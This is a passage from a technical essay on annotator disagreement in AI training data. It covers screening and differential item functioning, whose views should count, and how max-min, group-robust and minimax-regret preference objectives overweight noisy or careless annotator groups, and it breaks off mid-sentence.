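Goyal and colleagues designed their entry test to avoid prejudging the question they were studying. They left ambiguous examples about African American or LGBTQ people out of its 50 screening questions, because including them would have meant declaring one answer correct. Candidates needed at least 75% to pass and saw an explanation whenever they got a question wrong. Explanations are useful when the answer is clear, but on disputed questions they would have taught candidates to repeat the researchers' view.

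A developer can first test candidate gold questions on each group. Suppose ten attentive members of each group answer every question, and the developer keeps a question only if the same answer gets at least eight votes in each group. In the example pool, about 98% of uncontested items would pass, and practically no contested items would. Majority and minority members would then both average 95% on the gold questions. If the correct answer to half the questions were "harmful", annotators who answered at random or always gave the same answer would average 50%.

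Shared questions test attention and basic understanding, but not knowledge that only one group has. To test that knowledge, speakers of a dialect could write questions about what a phrase means in context, and other speakers of it could check the answers. The developer could then assign posts in that dialect to annotators who pass, regardless of their race or whether they agree with the speakers about which remarks are acceptable.

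### When groups read the same question differently

In educational testing, a question shows differential item functioning when people from different groups answer it differently despite having the same underlying ability or attitude. If a maths problem relies on the rules of cricket, pupils who have never seen the game will do worse on it than equally able pupils who have. Test designers find such questions by comparing pupils from different groups who have the same score on the rest of the test.

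The word "helpful" can cause the same problem in annotation. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have lost their job. Some replies give accurate facts about benefits in a cold tone, and others are warm but contain no facts. Two groups of annotators answer three yes-or-no questions about many such replies, and the invented figures show how often each group says yes.

| Question | Cold, factual reply: group A | Cold, factual reply: group B | Warm, vague reply: group A | Warm, vague reply: group B |
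|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give accurate facts? | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Does it show sympathy? | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The groups are equally good at recognising facts and sympathy. They differ only in how they interpret "helpful", which group A takes to mean informative and group B takes to mean supportive. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would find that members of different groups agree roughly a quarter of the time, and might conclude that one group was incompetent.

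A statistical model can separate a general tendency to say yes from a different reading of one question. A simple version for hate speech is

log-odds of "yes" = hatefulness of the comment − threshold of the question + severity of the rater + group's shift on this question

A severe rater says yes more readily to every question, while the last term affects one question for one group. If that term is large for one question and near zero for the others, the group probably reads that question differently. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses a model in which raters of different severity give different answers. The model requires only that each rater interpret the questions consistently.

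*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) looked for such differences in people's answers to several questions about hate speech. Patterns of answers differed by age and personality, though the paper cautions that these differences do not directly reveal different beliefs. The evidence comes from a demanding test called strict invariance. Among other things, it requires the unexplained variation in answers to be equal between groups, so a group can fail it just by answering more erratically.

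Experts can misread a task because of their training. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues asked people to match the skin tone in photographs to a ten-point scale. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing, which makes sense in medicine. The researchers wanted to know how people perceive the person in the picture, so they recruited photographers instead. Screening annotators for medical knowledge would have favoured the people who misread the task.

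Annotators can also come to interpret a rating scale differently without anyone noticing. In the main study, annotators from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana agreed closely with others in their own country, scoring 0.86 to 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But ratings differed systematically between countries. The researchers suggest that annotators in different countries understood the scale's categories differently.

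When groups read a question differently, which reading is right depends on what the developer meant. If the developer meant "informative", group B has misread the question. If the developer left "helpful" open, as Anthropic did with its annotators, both readings are legitimate. To find out whether group B also has a different standard, the developer can state a definition, then ask annotators separately whether the reply fits it and whether they personally find the reply helpful. The table shows what to expect when there is only one cause.

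| Cause | Does the reply fit the definition? | Do you find it helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Groups agree | Groups agree |
| Missing knowledge | Groups differ until they have the fact | Groups differ until they have the fact |
| Different standard | Groups agree | Groups still differ |

### Clearer instructions and discussion

Clarifying the instructions works best when they caused the problem. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes ambiguity as arising from the item and the guidelines together, so that even an expert would not know how to label the item. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting annotators say that an item cannot be labelled, which helps separate unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information.

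Some disagreement remains after the rules improve. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines, revised the guidelines, and then had five annotators label each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreement reflects real differences rather than unclear rules. The 1% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an unclear rule often has two plausible readings, which would split five people between two labels. Even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

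Annotators can also discuss the cases they disagree on. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) treats ambiguity and disagreement as separate problems and uses discussion as one remedy. It reports that earlier projects resolved disagreements effectively just by having annotators reflect on their answers, and that the best form of discussion depends on the task and the participants.

Agreement after a discussion may come from a new fact, a clearer reading of the rule or pressure to conform. Minority members would feel most of that pressure, because they would outnumber the others on only about 3% of five-person panels drawn at random from the example pool. The developer should therefore collect private answers before and after the discussion and ask people who changed their minds to explain why. Unlike "Everyone else thought it was fine," an explanation such as "I didn't know the phrase meant that" points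 to an error.

Even a careful procedure can leave a shared mistake in place. Sap and colleagues note that many hate speech data sets used detailed definitions, and that some used annotators chosen for similar politics. Other researchers still found bias against African American English in some of those data sets.

### Which sincere views should count

Sap and colleagues' larger group of annotators is a hard test for any rule that protects sincere minorities. An established scale measured their racist beliefs, including denial of racial inequality and resentment towards racial minorities. Annotators who scored higher found five anti-Black posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found a significant link in the same direction. Both links are much clearer than the one between racist beliefs and seeing racism in African American English,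 which had a correlation of only 0.09 in the first study.

The first study used three attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the main result. Annotators with racist beliefs could understand a post fully, explain their rating and give the same rating a month later. That consistency would show that they hold the view, but not that a developer should train a model on their ratings.

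*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the central challenge for statisticians is deciding whether to estimate average preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each person, or a combination that is robust to conflicting preferences. More data would make any of these estimates more precise but wouldn't show which one a developer should use.

Goyal and colleagues want the people a comment is likely to target to decide its correct label. Targets know things about the harm that outsiders can miss, which is a strong reason to trust their judgment of it. But they may disagree among themselves, and some comments set two groups against each other. If a gay writer attacks a religion's teaching on homosexuality, both gay people and believers could claim to be the target.

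Sap and colleagues urge developers to consider everyone a system affects and to shift power towards the targets of oppression. These aims can conflict, because the people affected include those with racist beliefs. Some dataset creators have avoided the conflict by choosing annotators with liberal views. This is defensible if they want annotators who will apply a particular definition of racism, but presenting the resulting labels as public opinion would be misleading.

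Schumann and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators from the region where people will use the system. Local annotators may understand the context better, but the local majority may hold the prejudice that the system should detect. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe another option, a 2022 method called jury learning, in which the developer chooses the mix of annotators that a model should represent. This makes the choice visible, but the developer still has to decide who belongs on the jury.

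Much of the conflict arises because the developer asks one question but needs answers to several. Speakers of a dialect know best what a phrase means in it, and members of a targeted group know best how a remark affects them. An annotator's racist beliefs are a good reason not to use that person's ratings to represent how Black readers experience a remark. Whether a platform should remove the remark is a policy decision, which requires authority as well as knowledge. A developer who says that annotators make that decision on the public's behalf needs a public justification for excluding people because of their beliefs, and a low reliability score does not provide one.

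## Why max-min training favours the group that fits worst

In ordinary preference training, a group's influence depends on how many comparisons it supplies, so a small group has little. A developer who wants a minority's sincere views to count can instead use a max-min objective, which trains for the worst-off group. But this objective identifies that group by its low reward or high loss, and careless answers can produce either.

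### How averaging neglects small groups

When several groups compare the same replies, a reward model fitted to all their answers learns the average:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_u (share of answers from group u) × P_u(A preferred to B)

Suppose the example pool compares pairs of replies, and the five careless people choose at random. On a contested pair, the averaged reward gives the majority's preferred reply a probability of 79%. A language model trained on that reward can then produce the majority's preferred reply almost every time. Chakraborty and colleagues derived a lower bound on how far a model trained this way falls short of the best model for a particular group. The bound grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

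They also measured the effect on a single reward model, using two groups of simulated users with different preferences. The table shows how often the model's ranking of two replies matched each group's.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had already occurred when the majority was twice the size of the minority. At ten to one, the model more often favoured the reply the minority had rejected than the one the minority had chosen.

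### What MaxMin-RLHF optimises

To prevent this, Chakraborty and colleagues apply the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which holds that a society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. Once MaxMin-RLHF has a reward r_u for each group, it looks for the policy π (the language model's way of choosing replies) that maximises

min over groups u of [average of r_u under π − λ × D(π, π_ref)]

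D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and the reference policy π_ref, and a larger λ penalises this divergence more strongly. At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's value under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest value, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. When another group has the lowest value, the updates switch to that group.

In a first test with the small language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences did not conflict.

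The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged how often each trained model's replies beat those of the original model. The table gives the win rates under the preferences of the minority group in the uneven data.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
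| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The comparison with the last row overstates MaxMin-RLHF's advantage, because its reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split groups. Against a single reward model trained on equal groups, its advantage was 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone could move a win rate by about 7 points, although the advantage appeared in all three pairs. MaxMin-RLHF also did slightly better for the other group each time, so the minority's gain did not make that group worse off.

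The results show that max-min training can help a neglected group when every group's answers express a real preference. Because none of the simulated users was careless, the results do not show what happens when one group's answers are mostly noise.

### Group robust optimisation

Max-min training can also work directly on the loss, without separate reward models. The general technique is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible data distributions. In the group version, the set contains every mixture of the groups' data. A mixture's average loss can't be higher than the loss of its worst group, so the method minimises the largest group loss.

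Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this idea to direct preference optimization. They describe training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the language model to reduce the weighted loss, and the other adjusts the group weights to increase it. At each step, the algorithm draws a group with probability proportional to its size, takes one of its comparisons and updates the group's weight:

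new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss × N / N_g)

Here N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from group g, and η sets the speed of the change. The factor N/N_g makes up for drawing small groups less often. If a group supplies 5% of the data, the algorithm draws it about once in 20 steps, but each draw counts 20 times as much.

Giving every group equal weight would also compensate for differences in group size. In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues found that this kind of reweighting did worse than their method when one group's preferences were harder to learn. Extra weight helps such a group if more training can reduce its loss. But the weight update depends only on how large the loss is, not on whether training could reduce it.

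The difference adds up quickly. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.20 at every step and another has 0.69. With η = 0.01 and equal starting weights, the second group's weight is about 140 times the first's after 1,000 steps.

A common refinement widens the gap by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of labels from the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This makes sense when every group labels carefully, because a model can memorise a small group's labels. Its training loss on that group may then be far lower than its loss on new examples, and the likely size of this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But small groups are also the easiest to fill with careless people. If each annotator in the example pool supplies 20 labels and C = 1, the refinement adds 0.025 to the loss of the 80 majority members and 0.10 to that of the five careless people. The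 ratio of 140 then rises to about 300.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-scoring country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two countries whose weights increased had already scored worst before preference training, which suggests that the original model contained less information about their views.

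This experiment could not reveal a problem with noise. For each question, the researchers took a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random alternative as the loser, so a country split almost evenly looked as decided as one that was nearly unanimous.

The paper acknowledges that a worst-case objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. It offers a setting that balances worst-case against average performance, but does not specify how to choose its value.

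### One noisy group limits everyone's predictions

Log loss shows why noise attracts weight. If a model gives probability q to "not harmful", its loss is −ln q when an annotator answers "not harmful" and −ln(1 − q) when the answer is "harmful". Suppose attentive annotators answer "not harmful" 95% of the time on some items, and a group of careless annotators answers at random. Their average losses are

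attentive: −0.95 × ln q − 0.05 × ln(1 − q)

random: −0.5 × ln q − 0.5 × ln(1 − q)

The attentive group's loss reaches its minimum of 0.20 at q = 95%, and the random group's reaches its minimum of 0.69 at q = 50%. These minimums are the groups' irreducible noise, which means no model can achieve a lower loss on their labels.

| Probability of "not harmful" | Attentive group's loss | Random group's loss | Larger loss |
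|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

Any prediction other than 50% raises the random group's loss above 0.69. At 50%, both groups have a loss of 0.69, because the model gives both answers the same probability. The max-min prediction is therefore 50%, even if the attentive group has a thousand members and the random group has three. A max-min objective protects small minorities by ignoring group size, but this also lets a few careless people outweigh everyone else.

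The effect is less obvious when only part of a group is careless. When people compare pairs of replies, clustering can place all five careless people with the 15 minority members, as described earlier. The table shows the probability a model would then learn to assign to the majority's preferred reply if it made one prediction per pair for everyone and minimised the larger of the two groups' average losses. The calculation assumes that 25% of pairs are contested.

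| Training | Uncontested pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all hundred people | 93% | 79% |
| Max-min, no careless people | 95% | 50% |
| Max-min, careless people in the minority's cluster | 86% | 32% |
| Max-min, random choosers as a third group | 50% | 50% |

Without careless annotators, max-min training works as intended. The model remains confident where the groups agree and compromises where they disagree. Adding five annotators who choose at random to the minority's cluster raises that cluster's loss, so the objective gives it about 81% of the weight instead of half. The model then becomes less confident on uncontested pairs and favours the minority's reply on contested ones, even though the sincere annotators' preferences haven't changed.

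The sincere minority members' average loss falls slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29, while the majority's rises from 0.32 to 0.46. This shift has nothing to do with what the minority values or how badly the model served it before, though someone who wants to protect minorities might welcome it. If the careless people had joined the majority's cluster, they would have shifted the weight towards the majority.

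Sincere disagreement within a group can also cause high irreducible noise, as carelessness does. If half the members call each item harmful and half do not, the group's lowest possible loss is also 0.69. This matters for groups defined by age or gender, whose members often disagree among themselves. A max-min objective can give such a group more weight than a small minority with a strong shared view, because the minority's labels are easier to fit.

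Ramesh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting each annotator's group in the prompt. The model can then predict 50% for a random group and 95% for an attentive one. But the objective still depends on the largest loss, and the random group's loss cannot fall below 0.69. Any prediction from 50% to about 99.9999% for the attentive group keeps that group's loss at or below 0.69, so the objective has the same value for all of them. Most of the training weight goes to the random group, from which the model has nothing left to learn. A developer would also need to know each user's group when the system is in use.

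### A flat reward can stop training altogether

MaxMin-RLHF compares rewards instead of losses, but a group that chooses at random causes a similar problem. The reward model that best fits this group gives every reply the same score, so no change in the language model can raise the group's reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Attentive annotators prefer A 95% of the time, which puts its reward 2.94 points above B's. We set each group's average reward under the reference policy to zero, so A scores +1.47 and B scores −1.47 for the attentive group, and both score 0 for the random group. With λ = 1, the best policy for the attentive group gives A 95% of the time. Its average reward for that group is 1.32, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.49 leaves a value of 0.83. For the random group, the same policy has a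 reward of 0 and the same penalty, so its value is −0.49.

A max-min objective therefore counts the random group as badly off, though its members showed no preference for either reply. The only way to improve its value is to reduce the penalty by moving back towards the reference policy. The argument holds for any number of prompts and groups:

- Under the reference policy, every group has a value of 0.
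- Under any other policy, the random group's value is −λ × D, which is below 0.
- The worst-off group's value is therefore highest under the reference policy, and only there.

Training achieves nothing, even on prompts where every attentive person agrees. In MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm, the random group becomes the worst off as soon as the other groups gain. The next update cannot raise that group's reward, so it only reduces the penalty, which undoes some of the other groups' gains.

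If the reward model instead memorises accidental patterns in a few random choices, max-min training may pursue preferences that nobody has.

When only some members of a group choose carelessly, training slows but doesn't stop. In the cluster with 15 minority members and five random choosers, the reward gap between two replies falls from 2.94 to 1.64. If the reference policy is again evenly split and λ = 1, the max-min policy gives the majority's preferred reply 85% of the time on uncontested prompts instead of 95%. On contested prompts, it gives the minority's preferred reply 80% of the time instead of 50%.

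### The worst-off group depends on the chosen zero

These results depend on where each reward scale has its zero, because comparisons determine only the difference between two replies' rewards. Adding ten points to a group's reward for every reply to a prompt leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it raises the group's average reward by ten and can change which group appears worst off. In the two-reply example, three natural choices of zero fit the annotators' answers equally well.

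| Reply with a reward of zero | Attentive group's rewards for A and B | Random group's rewards for A and B | How often the max-min policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy's average reply | +1.47, −1.47 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| The group's least preferred reply | +2.94, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| The group's most preferred reply | 0, −2.94 | 0, 0 | 95% |

With the last choice, the attentive group's reward is never higher than the random group's, so training proceeds as if the random group were not there. If a developer compares groups' rewards without fixing a zero, an arbitrary feature of the reward models determines which group training helps.

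*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same ambiguity in a related problem, where a trained model must beat the reference model on safety by a set margin. Measuring the improvement over the reference model cancels any constant added to the scores of all replies to a prompt. This convention is sensible for max-min training because it compares how much each group has gained from training. However, it is also the convention in the first row, under which a random group blocks all progress.

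Their mathematics confirms the result in another way. Huang and colleagues show that a developer can often solve a max-min problem in two stages: find the most unfavourable weighted mixture of the groups' rewards, then train once on that mixture. For a mixed reward r, the best value that any policy can reach is

λ × average over prompts of ln(average of e^(r/λ) under the reference policy)

If every group's reward averages zero under the reference policy, this value cannot be negative, and it is zero when r is flat. The random group's reward is flat, so the worst-case mixture can consist entirely of that reward. Training on it leaves the reference policy unchanged.

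### SharedRep-RLHF and small minorities

*SharedRep-RLHF* links low reward to noise more directly. It presents a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, or spreads its probability most widely over different replies. A group's ideal policy is the one that ordinary preference training would reach using only that group's reward. It gives each reply a probability proportional to the reply's reference probability times e^(r/λ).

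Random choosers have a flat reward, so their ideal policy is the reference policy. If that policy spreads probability fairly evenly across responses, its entropy will be higher than that of a policy shaped by strong preferences. By the lemma, max-min training would then select the careless group, which agrees with the calculation above.

However, the lemma does not always hold. For example, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy or entropy. The proof fails because it drops a term that differs between groups and replaces the max-min policy with each group's own ideal policy.

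The reference policy can also make entropy a misleading sign of which group is worst off. Suppose the reference policy gives reply A 95% of the time. The random group's ideal policy then has an entropy of only 0.20. An attentive group that prefers B by 2.94 points has an ideal policy split evenly between the replies, with an entropy of 0.69. Under the lemma, the attentive group would count as worst off, even though the random group would be the one to block training if we measured gains from the reference policy. High entropy is therefore a useful warning sign only when the reference policy is undecided and the reward scales share a sensible zero.

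The paper's main concern is that reward estimates for small groups are inaccurate even when everyone is careful. In a repeat of the film review experiment with smaller minorities, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results approached parity with the majority's. A group with a quarter as many comparisons has roughly twice the estimation error, so the objective may give the minority plenty of weight and still train the model towards a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

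The paper implements its remedy of shared features by modelling each group's reward as a mixture of common traits, so a group's own answers only have to determine its mixture. The table shows the minority's average score in two simulated tasks. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations.

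| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: separate rewards | Reviews: shared traits | Mathematics: separate rewards | Mathematics: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With perfect knowledge of the rewards, max-min training scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.42 on mathematics. Sharing traits closed part of that gap when the minority was small, but in mathematics separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%. Separate rewards also did better in mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so the 20% figure from the film reviews is not a general threshold.

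Both approaches in the paper's analysis subtract an allowance for estimation error from the rewards. With separate rewards, the allowance is larger for groups with less data, which makes small groups look even worse off, much as C/√n does. The shared method bases the allowance on the whole data set, so it is the same for every group.

These simulations do not test how the shared method handles careless annotators, because a fixed formula generated every choice without error. The method represents each group as a mixture of the shared traits, with non-negative shares that add up to one. It would therefore assign annotators who choose at random a preference they do not have, unless the traits in their mixture cancelled out.

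### Annotators who gain by misreporting

A method that helps whoever appears worst off also gives annotators a reason to appear worst off. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that an annotator can gain by lying about their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF. The proof uses two annotators and two actions, which we can think of as replies that differ in detail and warmth. Reply A has 0.5 units of each, while reply B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first annotator values only detail, and the second values both qualities equally.

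| | Value of reply A | Value of reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First annotator, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are honest, the max-min choice is reply A, which gives each of them a utility of 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, reply A appears to have no value for them, so the max-min choice becomes reply B. The first annotator's true utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls.

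The example assumes that the method always gives the same reply. A language model can vary its replies. If it did, the max-min policy in the dishonest case would give B about 57% of the time. The first annotator's payoff would be 0.64, so lying would still help. The proof also assumes perfect estimates of the reported rewards and leaves out the divergence penalty, which would limit how far a lie could move the model.

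A group can also manipulate the loss-based version by answering some questions at random. Suppose the 15 minority members in the example pool answer honestly on contested pairs but choose at random a quarter of the time on uncontested ones. This raises their group's loss and therefore its weight. The model would then give their preferred reply a probability of 67% on contested pairs instead of 50%. To a developer looking at the answers, the group would seem slightly careless about easy questions.

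Averaging can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest annotator can almost completely ruin the result of a method that maximises average welfare. They also prove that, with k annotators, a method that never rewards lying can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

Their compromise is to take the median of the annotators' estimated values for each feature of a reply, such as its detail or warmth, with an allowance for uncertainty. If the model can adjust each feature independently, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Neither a few extreme or random annotators nor a sincere minority of 15 in a pool of 100 can move the median much.

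## Objectives that allow for unequal noise between groups

Max-min training gives a careless group extra weight because it compares raw losses, and much of that group's loss is irreducible noise. A natural correction is to subtract the noise before comparing the groups. Statisticians call what remains regret:

regret on a group = the model's loss on the group − the lowest loss that any available model could reach on it

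A minimax regret objective minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the gap between the model's loss on a group and the lowest loss any model could achieve on it. A group with very noisy answers therefore no longer counts as badly served if the model's loss on it is already close to that minimum.

### A noiseless source and a coin flip

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with two sources of data. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must give the same estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the outcome.

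| Estimate | Loss, noiseless source | Loss, coin flip | Largest loss | Regret, noiseless source | Regret, coin flip | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The coin's randomness adds 0.25 to its loss whatever the estimate is, so max-min loss depends only on the coin. It selects 0.6, which is slightly closer than 0.3 to the coin's average of 0.5. Compared with 0.3, this lowers the coin's loss by 0.03 but raises the noiseless source's loss by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3. If every estimate were available, max-min loss would select 0.5, the coin's average, and minimax regret would still select 0.3, halfway between the two averages.

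Regret is not always the better objective. Agarwal and Zhang also give a counterexample with three models, shown here with their small constant set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss, first source | Loss, second source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks the second model, while max-min loss picks the third, which is barely worse on the first source and far better on the second. Minimax regret goes wrong because it measures the other two models against the first model's perfect score on the first source, even though the first model's loss of 1 on the second source rules it out as a compromise. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

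### Random answers still count as a target

The same calculation works for annotators. Suppose again that attentive annotators answer "not harmful" 95% of the time and a second group answers at random. Their irreducible noise is 0.20 and 0.69. If a model gives "not harmful" a probability of q, the regrets are

attentive: −0.95 × ln q − 0.05 × ln(1 − q) − 0.20

random: −0.5 × ln q − 0.5 × ln(1 − q) − 0.69

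Between 50% and 95%, raising q lowers the attentive group's regret and raises the random group's. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal, which gives

0.45 × ln(q / (1 − q)) = 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49

The log-odds are then about 1.1, and q is about 75%.

| Probability of "not harmful" | Attentive group's regret | Random group's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (max-min loss) | 0.49 | 0 |
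| 75% (minimax regret) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 95% (random labels removed) | 0 | 0.83 |

Minimax regret removes the noise level from the comparison, but it still uses the random answers as a target. It pulls the model towards 50%, as if the group believed that half of all items were harmful, and the size of the group makes no difference, as with max-min loss. Averaging over everyone in the example pool gives about 93% on uncontested pairs, so minimax regret does more damage here than ordinary training.

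The next table extends the earlier calculation for the pool, in which 25% of pairs are contested and all five careless people choose at random. It shows the probability that one shared model assigns to the majority's preferred reply.

| Where the careless people are | Objective | Uncontested pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Either | 95% | 50% |
| In the minority's cluster | Max-min loss | 86% | 32% |
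| In the minority's cluster | Minimax regret | 90% | 58% |
| In a group of their own | Max-min loss | 50% | 50% |
| In a group of their own | Minimax regret | 81% | 50% |

When the careless people join the minority's cluster, max-min loss gives that cluster about 81% of the weight and minimax regret gives it about 47%. The careless people then dilute the minority instead of amplifying it, because their random choices make the cluster's preference look weaker than it is. The sincere members' preferred reply gets 42% on contested pairs instead of 50%. Restoring the 50% would require removing the careless answers within each group, as NUTMEG attempts to do.

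Using regret also keeps the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards from affecting MaxMin-RLHF. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes the value of the current policy and the group's best policy by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. In the earlier example with two replies, a minimax regret policy would give the attentive group's preferred reply 78% of the time. The random group no longer stops training altogether, but it still keeps that rate well below the 95% that attentive annotators would choose.

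### Best losses that look too low

Nobody knows a group's lowest possible loss, so a developer has to estimate it. Agarwal and Zhang's method fits the best available model to the group's training data and subtracts that model's loss on the same data. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, do the same for groups that are known in advance.

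Subtracting each group's best loss works badly for small groups if the model is flexible. Suppose the five careless people supply 20 labels each. A large neural network can memorise all 100 labels, so the group's best loss appears to be 0 instead of 0.69. The group's apparent regret then equals its whole loss, which is at least 0.69 whatever the shared model predicts. The attentive group's regret is at most 0.49 for predictions between 50% and 95%, so the objective chooses 50%, as max-min loss does.

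Less flexible models reduce the error but don't remove it. By a standard approximation, fitting d parameters to n labels gives a training loss about d/(2n) below the true loss of the best model. With ten parameters, the gap is about 0.05 for the careless people's 100 labels and 0.003 for the majority's 1,600. The error therefore makes small groups look worse served than they are.

A developer can avoid this by fitting the group's best model on some of its labels and measuring both models' losses on the rest. But this can cause the opposite error, because a model trained on few labels usually does worse on new ones than the best possible model would. The estimate of the group's best loss is then too high, and the estimate of its regret too low. The 15 minority members would supply 300 labels at the same rate, only about 75 of them on contested items. If the group's own model has not learned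 the group's view from so few labels, the estimated regret may be low even when the shared model serves the minority poorly. Repeating the split several times would show how uncertain the estimate is.

Agarwal and Zhang also propose a scaled version, which divides each group's regret by a number that is larger for rarer groups. If the pool's 95 attentive people formed one group and the five who answer at random formed another, with 2,000 labels in total, the divisor would be about 4.7 times as large for the random group. The prediction would then rise from 75% to about 83%. Scaling therefore reduces the influence of small groups, whereas the C/√n refinement increases it. A sincere minority of five people would lose influence too.

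### Subtracting a baseline, or ignoring the scatter

The same problem arises when developers train language models on many kinds of text. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that reweighting data domains during training has improved large language models. Some domains are harder to predict than others however good the model is, so raw loss is a poor guide to where more training would help. Better algorithms for max-min loss do not remove this difficulty. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee for training a single artificial neuron when some labels are arbitrarily wrong, but the error it allows grows with the best model's loss on its worst group. If one group gives yes-or-no labels at random, the best model's squared loss on that group is at least 0.25, which weakens the guarantee for every group.

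A developer can make the losses more comparable by training one baseline model first and subtracting its loss on each group:

excess loss = new model's loss on the group − baseline model's loss on the group

Comparing every group's loss with a common baseline takes less computation than fitting a separate best model for each group. But as Mo and colleagues point out, it pulls the solution towards the baseline. In the example with one attentive and one random group, if the baseline predicts anything between 50% and 95%, the best max-min answer is the baseline's prediction, because any change would raise one group's loss above the baseline's.

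The result extends to the whole pool if the baseline minimises the average loss over everyone and the new model is of the same kind. No other model can then improve every group's result, so training to minimise the largest excess loss returns the baseline. Careless annotators do little harm, since the model keeps its 93% on uncontested pairs, but the minority gains nothing, because the majority's reply keeps its 79% on contested ones. In practice a baseline may be smaller or less well trained, which leaves room for improvement, but how much the method protects a minority then depends on where the baseline is weak. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, reach similar conclusions about treatments studied at several sites. They find that worst-case loss overfits the noisier populations and that results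 measured against a baseline are sensitive to the choice of baseline.

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid estimating a best loss at all. They use the fact that squared loss splits into two parts:

loss on a group = average squared distance from the group's true average answers + variance of its answers

The variance is noise, and it is the same for every model. To measure the distance alone, they add an adversary that looks for a pattern in the model's errors. For each group, the adversary chooses a function f of the item that maximises

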